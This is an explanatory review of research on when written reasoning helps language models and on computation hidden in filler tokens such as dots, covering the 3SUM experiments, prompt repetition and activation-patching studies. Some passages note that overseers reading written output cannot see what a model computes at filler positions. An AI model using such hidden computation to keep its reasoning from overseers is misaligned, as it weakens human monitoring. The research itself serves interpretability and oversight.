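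Written steps can help by adding serial depth or by making the task learnable, and an experiment has to separate the two. Li, Liu and colleagues did this in small networks. They compared networks that answered directly, networks that wrote their steps, and a control group trained to output the correct intermediate results at the input positions without reading them back. The control networks received the same extra information in training as those that wrote their steps, but no extra serial depth. On permutations of five objects, their accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, which is chance, while the networks that wrote their steps did well. On addition modulo 7, which can be computed in parallel, shallow control networks handled moderate lengths. These results are good evidence for the serial-depth explanation, at least in networks trained from scratch on one task.

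### Where written steps raise accuracy

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, ran the broadest test on pretrained models. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average accuracy on all other tasks was 56.8 per cent with chain of thought and 56.1 per cent without it.

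They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought improved scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It helped little or not at all on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, contains both kinds of question, and up to 95 per cent of the gain on it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

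To find out what the written steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. The model first turned a word problem into a short Python program. Then the model either gave the program's result without written steps or worked through the program in writing, or a Python interpreter ran it. In most cases, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the program in writing helped much more, and using the interpreter helped most. This fits the theory well, because execution is where each line needs values from earlier lines.

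Chain of thought gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though its questions require the model to combine several facts. A theory of serial depth doesn't predict a gain there, because a network with dozens of layers has enough depth for a few lookups in sequence. StrategyQA questions were also designed to need several steps, and 10 of the 14 models did show a consistent gain on them, though the steps involve little calculation. The comparisons did not equalise computation. A model that writes 300 tokens does far more computation than one that writes a single token, and that alone might account for some of the gain.

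### Accuracy and the number of steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) offers a more direct test, because it also sorts questions by the number of steps they need. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in May 2026, after seeing part of the data (one model's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU). The study covers three open models and five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short Python functions). Without CoT, the models were limited to 32 tokens for most answers, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with written steps.

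| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The gains are 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had also predicted, wrongly, that written steps would do harm on shallow questions. An early draft reported such harm only because the scoring program took the first capital letter in a response as the answer, and that letter was usually the "A" at the start of a list of options. The large drop for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval is still unexplained.

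Without written steps, accuracy falls as problems get longer. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B solved about 54 per cent of problems with one to three steps, 18 per cent of those with four to six, and one of the 14 problems with seven or more. With written steps, it stayed above 91 per cent in all three groups. On MATH, accuracy fell from 45.5 to 15.4 per cent without written steps and only from 88.3 to 82.7 per cent with them. The paper reports a similar decline for HumanEval, but those figures are unreliable because they average 15.9 per cent over all questions, which was the model's score before Kurtulush corrected a second scoring error. The corrected score was 62.2 per cent.

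Memorised answers don't explain the results in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and the gains remained between 59.8 and 65.4 points. The near-zero gains on MMLU and ARC are harder to interpret, because the models may have seen these questions in training and a model that already scores 95 per cent has little room to improve.

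The classification of the benchmarks is also weak. Kurtulush assigned each one a basic type of computation, such as chained calculation or parity, and had a separate language model classify individual questions as a check. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.293, against a registered target of 0.7. The two classifications agreed on 96 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 1.5 per cent of ARC questions. Kurtulush argues that the hypotheses depend only on broader depth classes, in which GSM8K is "P-complete" and MMLU is "TC0". But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so they don't apply to a benchmark whose problems have at most about eight steps.

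The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of serial depth. Finding the cost of three pens and five books takes two multiplications and one addition, but the multiplications can be done in parallel. Problems with more steps also tend to have more text and more quantities to keep apart. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, or about eight per step for a problem with about eight steps, so it is not clear that it runs out of depth.

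The learning explanation predicts much the same decline. Internet text presumably contains many worked solutions but few six-step problems solved with only the answer written down, so a model would get a lot of practice at single steps and little at chaining them internally. Accuracy on the state-tracking benchmark discussed above broke down where sensitivity jumps, which is some reason to take this explanation seriously for large models. Kurtulush's data fit either explanation and, as the paper acknowledges, the simpler view that more computation gives better answers.

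### The distance between the theorem and real prompts

Kurtulush derived the hypotheses from a theorem in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024), which proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The theorem concerns a chain of L lookups in L tables. The result of each lookup, together with an extra number from the end of the prompt, determines which entry to look up in the next table.

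The prompt gives the tables in reverse order. A token can only draw on earlier tokens, so what the model computes at the last table can't depend on which of its entries the question will need. The tokens at the end of the prompt have to collect the results one after another, roughly one per layer. Chen and colleagues proved that a network with L layers fails at this task unless it is very wide, while a small network with L + 1 layers succeeds. A single-layer model also succeeds if it writes L intermediate results.

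"Very wide" has an exact meaning here. Let H be the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per stored value, and n the length of the prompt. The theorem guarantees failure when

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, so the left side is 57,344. It has 28 layers, so the right side is the 2^112-th root of n. Kurtulush solved for n and found that the guarantee begins at prompts of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10^34 digits. The benchmark prompts had between a hundred and a few thousand tokens. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the guarantee begins at about 10^(10^77.8) tokens.

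Even for a network with one layer and the same heads, the formula gives 57,344^16, or about 10^76 tokens, so depth isn't the only reason for such large numbers. Chen and colleagues wanted a bound they could prove for every fixed depth. Real networks may fail at far shorter lengths, but no theorem shows that they must. Kurtulush had registered the hypotheses as predictions of the bound, but after doing this calculation, reclassified the bound as a motivation for them.

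The lookup task also doesn't closely match ordinary questions. Each table takes two inputs, the previous result and a new number, whereas a question such as "Who taught the mother of the president?" involves a plain chain, in which each step uses only the previous result. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it is still unknown whether the same kind of bound can be proved for plain chains.

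This problem affects the positive half of the theory less, because a construction that lets a small network solve a task with written steps doesn't depend on prompts being enormous. The negative half, the claim that a model can't solve the task without those steps, has no proof at practical lengths. The theorem therefore suggests the pattern observed on benchmarks but does not imply it.

### How much models do without written steps

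*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures how much models can do without written steps. The study was led by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and covered 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The researchers tested them on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and restrictions on the output format to block any reasoning before the answer. For each model they estimated a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for questions that the model gets right half the time. People could use a calculator, pencil and paper.

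GPT-5.5 reached a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon doubled every 373 days (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve it in eight attempts. On this measure, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

The three-minute figure is rough. Human times for some benchmarks came from existing data and small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. Some questions test recall, so a model may immediately answer something a person would have to work out. The researchers dropped every question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts. The trend held when they used only questions with measured human times or left out any single model. Doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days.

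Progress has been faster with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier estimate of a doubling every 182 days for software tasks that models carry out as agents. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. The theory gives reason to expect such a widening gap, although the two trends come from different tasks.

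The growth in the horizon without written steps is harder to reconcile with a simple reading of the depth limit. A doubling every 373 days is roughly a hundredfold increase over seven years, and even the slow end of the interval gives about thirteenfold. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers. If the horizon had grown in proportion to depth, a current model would need more than 600 layers at the slow end and nearly 5,000 at the central estimate, far more than recent open models have. Most of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as wider layers, better training, more knowledge, or methods that do more of the work in parallel.

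None of this contradicts the theorems, which hold the number of layers fixed while the problem grows without limit. Each new model, by contrast, is a different network tested on questions of about the same length. Parallel methods, such as combining permutations in pairs, can also let a given number of layers handle long problems. The next model may therefore answer a question that its predecessor couldn't answer without written steps, even if both have the same number of layers. If depth were the limit, the horizon would stop growing among models with equal numbers of layers, even as their width and training data increased. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of layers in GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from the trend whether such a limit is near.

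## What did the 3SUM experiment show about computation without written reasoning?

The experiment showed that a small transformer can do useful computation at meaningless tokens. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it learned to solve 3SUM problems that it failed to learn without them. But the dots helped only with work that the network could do in parallel, and only after training in which half of the examples included the partial results in a suitable form. Pfau and colleagues used these results to predict when large language models would use such tokens.

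### Six pair sums and a row of dots

The earlier instance has four items: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. Adding the pairs first helps to find three items that sum to 00, because only one value can then complete each triple.

| Pair | Sum | Value needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
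| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The last three rows describe the same triple, so any one of them is enough for the answer "true".

In a chain of thought, the network writes these sums one after another. With dots in their place, the vector at the first dot can hold 11, the vector at the second 74, and so on. In one layer, attention at each dot reads two items and the MLP adds them. In the next layer, attention at each dot searches the list for the value that completes the triple. The position that produces the answer then checks whether any dot has found a match. This takes three layers, one fewer than the network had, however long the list is.

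### Why three items are harder than two

Each attention weight depends on only two positions. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied this limit with two tasks, Match2 and Match3. In Match2, the network gets a list of numbers and must mark each one that sums to zero, modulo some M, with another number in the list. A single attention head can do this by giving a high weight to any position that holds the missing number. In Match3, the network must mark each number that belongs to a zero-sum triple. Whether two numbers belong to such a triple depends on a third, which the attention weight can't take into account.

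Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot compute Match3 unless the number of heads or the size of the vectors grows as a power of the list's length. They conjecture that adding a fixed number of layers doesn't remove this requirement. 3SUM is a close relative of Match3 that has a single yes-or-no answer for the whole list.

Pfau and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of nested quantifiers. A list has a solution if "there exists an x, there exists a y and there exists a z" that sum to 00, which makes three levels of nesting. They suspect that a transformer can't resolve deep nesting in one forward pass without extra tokens. It can with enough filler tokens, because each token can represent one combination of values.

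Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later proved this for a slightly idealised transformer in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. A formula with k variables needs on the order of n^k filler tokens for an input of length n, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. Three variables and twelve items would give 12³ = 1,728 tokens. The pair method needs only 66, one per pair, because attention handles the last "there exists" without extra tokens.

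### The conjecture about running time

3SUM is also the subject of a separate, well-known conjecture about algorithms. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and the conjecture was that no algorithm takes only n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that people believed this largely because many had looked for a faster method without success.

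The conjecture is false. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented an algorithm from Anthropic that takes about n^1.9992 steps, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. For a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but any fixed reduction in the exponent refutes the conjecture. By 11 October, a machine-checked proof had lowered the exponent to 1.962, according to the tracking site Big O Speedrun. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then found a simpler algorithm and refuted the matching conjecture for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*.

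The 3SUM conjecture doesn't rule out a transformer solving the problem in one forward pass, because ordinary attention over n tokens already takes about n² steps, as many as the textbook method. The possible obstacles are the number of layers and the amount of information each position can hold, which the conjecture doesn't address.

The textbook algorithm solves 3SUM in n² steps without examining every triple, so counting triples doesn't by itself prove that the problem is difficult. This leaves a gap in the informal argument by Pfau and colleagues, who reason that n items form on the order of n³ triples, while an attention layer relates only n² pairs.

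### More width, but no more depth

The proof that a forward pass stays within TC0 also shows why filler tokens add no serial depth. It converts a transformer reading m tokens into a circuit of fixed depth whose size is some power of m. Suppose the size is m³. If n² dots follow a question of n tokens, m is roughly n² and the circuit has roughly n⁶ gates. Its size is still a power of n, and its depth is unchanged.

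Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough filler tokens, their idealised transformers can solve every problem in TC0, the converse that Pfau and colleagues had left open. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, gave the first proof that filler lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. The proof applies to networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits and may have different weights for each input length. Their construction assigns a token to every gate and wire of a circuit and uses two network layers to compute each circuit layer. They also trained two-layer transformers on parity, which the networks learned with filler tokens but apparently couldn't learn without them.

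More parallel computation can sometimes reduce the number of layers a step needs. A reply to the online essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that a step that would otherwise take more than three layers might fit into three if many dots share the work. The network could then use the remaining layers for further steps. The essay mentions another method, computing the outcome of every possible next step in parallel and keeping only the one that applies. Neither method helps if even the most parallel approach has more dependent steps than the network can fit into its layers.

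### Accuracy with and without dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of Meta's Llama model from random starting weights. Half of the training examples had dots between the question and the answer, and the other half had the pair sums written out. For comparison, they trained networks on questions and answers alone, for five times as many steps.

On lists of six three-digit items, the networks learned the task with or without dots. A gap in accuracy opened as the lists grew, and at twelve items the networks scored 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without, a level the paper describes as near random. Adding digits to each item had a similar effect. With eight items, a gap appeared only when each item had six digits, while with ten items three digits were enough.

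The paper attributes the failure without dots to limited expressive capacity, meaning that no setting of the weights would solve the task, but the evidence for this is weak. Success on short lists shows that the data format wasn't the problem, but training may have missed a solution for twelve items. The paper roughly estimates that the theoretical bound would allow a network of 10 million parameters to handle lists of up to 10,000 items. The conjecture about Match3 also concerns numbers whose range grows with the length of the list, whereas the three-digit items in the experiment can take only 1,000 values. As with parity, the difficulty of learning the task explains the failure at least as well.

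*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) also found that ordinary attention has trouble with triples. On Match3, it did worse than two designs that relate three positions at once, even as the number of layers and the amount of data grew. This result doesn't show whether ordinary attention lacks the capacity to solve the task or fails to learn how, either.

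### What the dots contain

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the dots held partial results. They took a network that had learned to solve 14-item lists using 184 dots, about two for each of the 91 pairs. They froze every layer except the last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent when 60 per cent of them were available. This fits the pair method, which needs only one dot per pair.

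A control tested whether the retrained layer could have done the missing work itself. It used lists of ten single-digit items, which a network can learn without dots, and the retrained layer reached 100 per cent accuracy with only 2 per cent of the dots. The steady rise in accuracy on the harder lists therefore probably reflects what the frozen layers had computed at the dots.

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the logit lens to a similar network. In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens were mostly digits from the input and the hidden calculation. In the last layer, the dot ranked first and one of these digits often ranked second, so Bharadwaj could recover a calculation by reading the second-ranked tokens.

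This is weaker evidence than it looks. The lists had only seven items, close to the length at which networks can solve the task without dots. Half of the training examples also had a written calculation where the others had dots. The second-ranked token may therefore be only the start of the written calculation that the network also learned to produce, and the network may not use it to reach the answer. Neither Bharadwaj nor Pfau and colleagues used activation patching to test whether it does.

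### 2SUM-Transform

Extra tokens can also help when a crucial piece of information comes last. In 2SUM-Transform, the network must count the pairs of items that sum to zero, which a transformer can normally do in one forward pass. But the experimenters shift every digit by a random amount, using one of ten sets of shifts, and only the last token of the question identifies which set they used. The network can't use that token at the items' positions, because they come before it.

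The filler in this task was a second copy of the disguised items, with dots in between. The network can use these later positions to undo the shifts and look for pairs. The copy adds no information, but it differs from question to question, so it isn't strictly filler, as a row of dots would be. Pfau and colleagues chose the task because it resembles a common use of language models, answering a question that follows a long document.

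| Condition | Best accuracy in five runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Original items written out | 95.1 |
| Filler | 93.6 |
| Immediate answer | 78.7 |
| Always the commonest answer | 63 |

Filler gave about 90 per cent of the gain from writing out the original items. Results varied considerably between runs, so these best scores overstate how reliably the networks learned. Networks in all conditions reached 75 per cent within the first pass over the data, which suggests that those answering immediately learned little beyond the statistics of the answers.

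### What the training data had to supply

Two further experiments on 3SUM matter most for large models because they concern what training data a network needs. In one, Pfau and colleagues removed the written sums and trained only on examples with dots. On lists of 14 items, all three networks stayed at about 71 per cent, no better than networks without dots. With dots, the networks still had just as many positions to compute at, but the training examples no longer showed what to compute there.

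The other experiment kept written calculations in half of the examples but changed the method to one closer to how a person might work. For the items A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the calculation first identifies triples whose first digits sum to zero modulo 10. A, B and C qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10. Their second digits sum to 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10, so this triple fails. B, C and D pass both checks. The calculation includes a second check only for triples that pass the first, so what the network writes later depends on earlier results.

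In eight of nine runs, networks trained on this mixture did not learn to use the dots. The remaining network, trained on lists of ten items, scored above 95 per cent, but it still reached 93 per cent with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

The original mixture presumably worked because the pair sums and the dots occupied matching positions. The network could learn to compute C + D at a given position, then do the same when that position held a dot. Kim and Suzuki's parity networks also needed training on intermediate results.

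Other choices made learning easier. The experimenters supplied the digits as ready-made vectors, added explicit position information to the items and the written sums, and matched the number of dots to the number of items. The position information matters because only position distinguishes one dot from another and determines which pair it should handle. Pfau and colleagues note that standard position encodings may not support the necessary calculation at every length. A user who adds dots to a prompt for a commercial model provides none of this help.

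### Predictions for large models

When the paper appeared, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown no gain from filler tokens on common question sets. Pfau and colleagues did not take this as the last word, and their remarks about large models amount to six predictions:

1. The transformer design doesn't prevent large models from using filler tokens, so models may start to benefit at larger scale.
2. Even the models of 2024 would benefit if training showed them how to split problems into parallel parts.
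3. Filler tokens will help with problems that have many independent parts, but won't let a model solve problems outside TC0, as chain of thought can.
4. Ordinary written reasoning will be a poor teacher of filler use, because its later steps depend on earlier ones.
5. Adding integers will be too simple to show a benefit in large models, though tasks in natural language may be complex enough.
6. Large models will learn to use filler tokens if two conditions hold: problems with a suitable parallel structure arise in natural language, and ordinary text contains enough demonstrations of parallel solutions.

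*Reading Between the Dots*, published in 2026, has since reported gains from filler tokens in large open-weight models.

The predictions matter for oversight because people who judge a model by its written output can't see what it computes at the dots. Sanford and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first condition. They suspect that language rarely requires a model to match three items with no other clues. For example, to connect a subject, a verb and an object, a model can use context to break the problem into pairs.

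The second condition concerns human-written text, but reinforcement learning could in principle reward hidden parallel computation without any demonstrations. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* says a model is unlikely to learn a general method for this by accident.

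## Do large models use filler tokens as the 3SUM experiment suggested?

Many large models use filler tokens, apparently without the special training that the 3SUM networks needed. In the two most closely studied models, the filler positions hold partial results that influence the answer, as the experiment suggested. However, the gains are not largest on the problems that split most easily into parallel parts, and one model gained even from filler that had no access to the question.

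### The null results of 2023

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots, which brought no benefit, according to *Reading Between the Dots*. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also showed no gain from filler in other tests that year. GPT-4 solved about ten percentage points more of the GSM8K word problems with filler, but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks. Most of the evidence suggested that models could not use filler unless training had prepared them to, which was consistent with what Pfau and colleagues later found in small networks.

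### Counting to 300 before the answer

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) overturned that conclusion for newer models. Greenblatt showed each model ten solved problems, then a new one, and told it to reply with only a number. In the filler condition, the prompt also included a line after the problem that counted from 1 to 100 or from 1 to 300. With Claude models, Greenblatt could also start the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written steps.

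One dataset contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The other had 907 mostly easy competition problems, one of which asks how many ways an octopus's eight tentacles can be handcuffed in pairs. Greenblatt assembled this second set because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 per cent of the better-known competition problems without written steps, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them.

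The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Repeats" means the prompt contained the problem ten times for arithmetic or five times for competition problems, with no filler. Gemini 3 Pro's plain competition score is the mean of two runs.

| Model | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeats | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
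| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.6 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |

Filler clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both datasets but had no measurable effect on GPT-4.1. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 21 points. That model can evidently use extra positions, because repeating the problem raised its arithmetic score by 15 points and filler raised its score on competition problems by about 7. Greenblatt does not explain the drop. Perhaps a long row of numbers after an arithmetic expression led the model to calculate the wrong thing.

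More filler helped up to a point. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8 per cent to 56.5 with a count to 30 as filler and to 58.7 with a count to 100, then fell to 55.5 with a count to 1,000. The content of the filler made little difference for this model. On competition problems, it scored 50 per cent with dots and 51 per cent with the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum", about the same as with counting.

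A reader suggested that the gain from filler tokens might arise because the prompt implies that a correct answer will follow. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that it would get filler tokens "to give you extra space" and then leaving them out. Accuracy was 45.8 per cent, against 45.2 when the prompt didn't mention filler and 51.1 with real filler. Calling the filler numbers "distractor tokens" did not reduce the gain. The gain in this model therefore comes from the tokens themselves.

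Greenblatt is more cautious about which skills benefit from filler tokens. They also helped on word problems, but the improvement could come from better arithmetic alone, because a model may understand a word problem and still get the arithmetic wrong.

### Repeating the problem

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repeating the prompt gave a similar benefit in Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models asked not to reason. Repetition did better than the plain prompt in 47 of 70 comparisons and worse in none. With reasoning switched on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive.

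The proposed explanation for why repeating a problem helps is that a token can draw only on earlier tokens. In the first copy, the model processes the opening words before it has read the question. In the second copy, every word can draw on the whole problem. The second copy of the items in 2SUM-Transform gave small networks the same advantage.

Repeating a problem gives the model extra positions and a second reading, while plain filler gives it only the extra positions. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 gained almost equally from both, which suggests that the second reading added little for that model. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B gained more from repeats than from filler. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain from repeats, and its score on competition problems rose from 19.2 to 21.9 per cent. Anthropic released it in March 2024, a month before Pfau and colleagues published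 their experiment.

### Larger gains on short chains of steps

Researchers can't look inside closed models, so Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, in *Reading Between the Dots*. They placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and showed the models five solved examples that also contained filler. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with filler.

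| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The same type of filler did not help equally in every case. Scrambled numbers or letters gave about ten points less than ordered ones on the first task. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen model gained four points on letters and nothing on addition. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as one would expect if the model has to process the question at the filler positions.

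Kimi K2.5, a later model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, also benefited from filler tokens when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. When it produced the filler itself, by writing out 25 numbers before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent. These scores cover only the 71 per cent of attempts in which it followed the instruction to write only filler.

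DeepSeek V3 doubled its score on the equations but gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic. The number of operations may partly explain the difference. The equations need four operations in a fixed pattern, which the five solved examples also show, while the arithmetic expressions need five to seven, arranged differently each time. This is only a guess, because nobody has varied the number of operations while keeping everything else equal.

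### What the models compute at the dots

Brauer and colleagues first looked at what the model attends to. Without filler, the position that produces the answer puts as much as 15.8 per cent of its attention on the question, peaking at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3 or 4 per cent, while 13 to 18 per cent goes to the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another, so information travels from the question to the filler and from there to the answer.

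When a question asked for the sum of two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at the first few dots and the second at later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

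The researchers also built a procedure that reads such values without knowing the right ones in advance. It collects the tokens that the logit lens finds across the dots in the second half of the layers, and subtracts whatever appears for every question. The right value was among the top two remaining tokens in 35 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the task and model. When a second language model interpreted the top 50, the rate rose to between 82 and 94 per cent.

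The higher figures depend partly on clues from words in the list. For DeepSeek V3 and sums of two facts, the second model identified both numbers in 82 per cent of cases, but in only 36 per cent when the researchers removed all the words. Names of chemical elements had helped it choose the right numbers. On the equations, which contain no such clues, the second model added nothing, and the procedure still recovered the middle value of the chain 82 per cent of the time.

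### Transplanting the contents of the dots

To test whether the answer depends on these values, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching. At each layer, a transformer stores a key and a value for every token, and later tokens attend to these instead of to the token itself. They ran the model on two problems that differed only in the fact, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93" and "the atomic number of tungsten plus 93". They then copied the keys and values stored at the dots from one run, the donor, into the other.

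The model's answer moved towards the donor's, which suggests that the dots carried information about the problem. The researchers ranked all possible tokens by the score the model gave them. Over 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11. On the equations, it rose from 236 to 15.

The model switched completely to the donor's answer less often, in 13 per cent of the fact problems and 6 per cent of the equations. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, but mostly to a number that was right for neither problem. The dots therefore influence the answer without determining it. The model still has direct access to the original question, and presumably combines information from it with the conflicting information from the dots.

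In the most precise test, which used sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues chose pairs of problems that shared one fact and transplanted only the 12 positions where the logit lens often found the other. This produced 93 per cent of the shift in rank produced by transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect. Different dots therefore hold different parts of the problem. Pfau and colleagues had supposed the same for pairs of numbers in 3SUM, but did not test it by patching.

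### One ordinary pass, spread over many positions

The equations show how this differs from written reasoning. In the example above, the model must go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, with each value depending on the one before. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens on 500 such problems in three conditions.

- **No filler:** the values appear one above the other at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top.
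- **25 dots:** the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but now across many of the dots.
- **Written steps:** each value appears just before the place where the model writes it.

With filler tokens, the model seems to do what it would have done in a single forward pass, but at many positions, as theory predicts. When the model writes out an intermediate result such as "81", that token goes back into the first layer. A value that forms at layer 40 of a filler dot is available to later dots only from layer 41 up, so the whole chain of steps still has to fit into one pass through the layers.

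The theory is less helpful in explaining why the same computation should succeed twice as often. One possibility is that a single position must hold several numbers in one vector, where they can interfere with each other, while many positions let the model keep them apart. The model may also repeat the same calculation at several positions, so that a mistake at one dot matters less. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task, not as proof that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

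### How much the choice of filler matters

Greenblatt found that most kinds of ordered filler work about equally well, as did Brauer and colleagues. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found much more variation. They tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, animals, fruits and US states. Their tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

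With ten solved examples and a count from 1 to 100, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and Llama 4 Maverick nearly 6, but neither gained measurably on arithmetic. GLM-5 did not benefit on either task. The largest gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of its replies despite the instruction not to, and the researchers discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems.

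Without solved examples in the prompt, some kinds of filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication, while others, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, made it worse. With five or ten examples, the kinds that had hurt its multiplication most helped it most. The examples probably matter because they show the model that the filler is part of the format.

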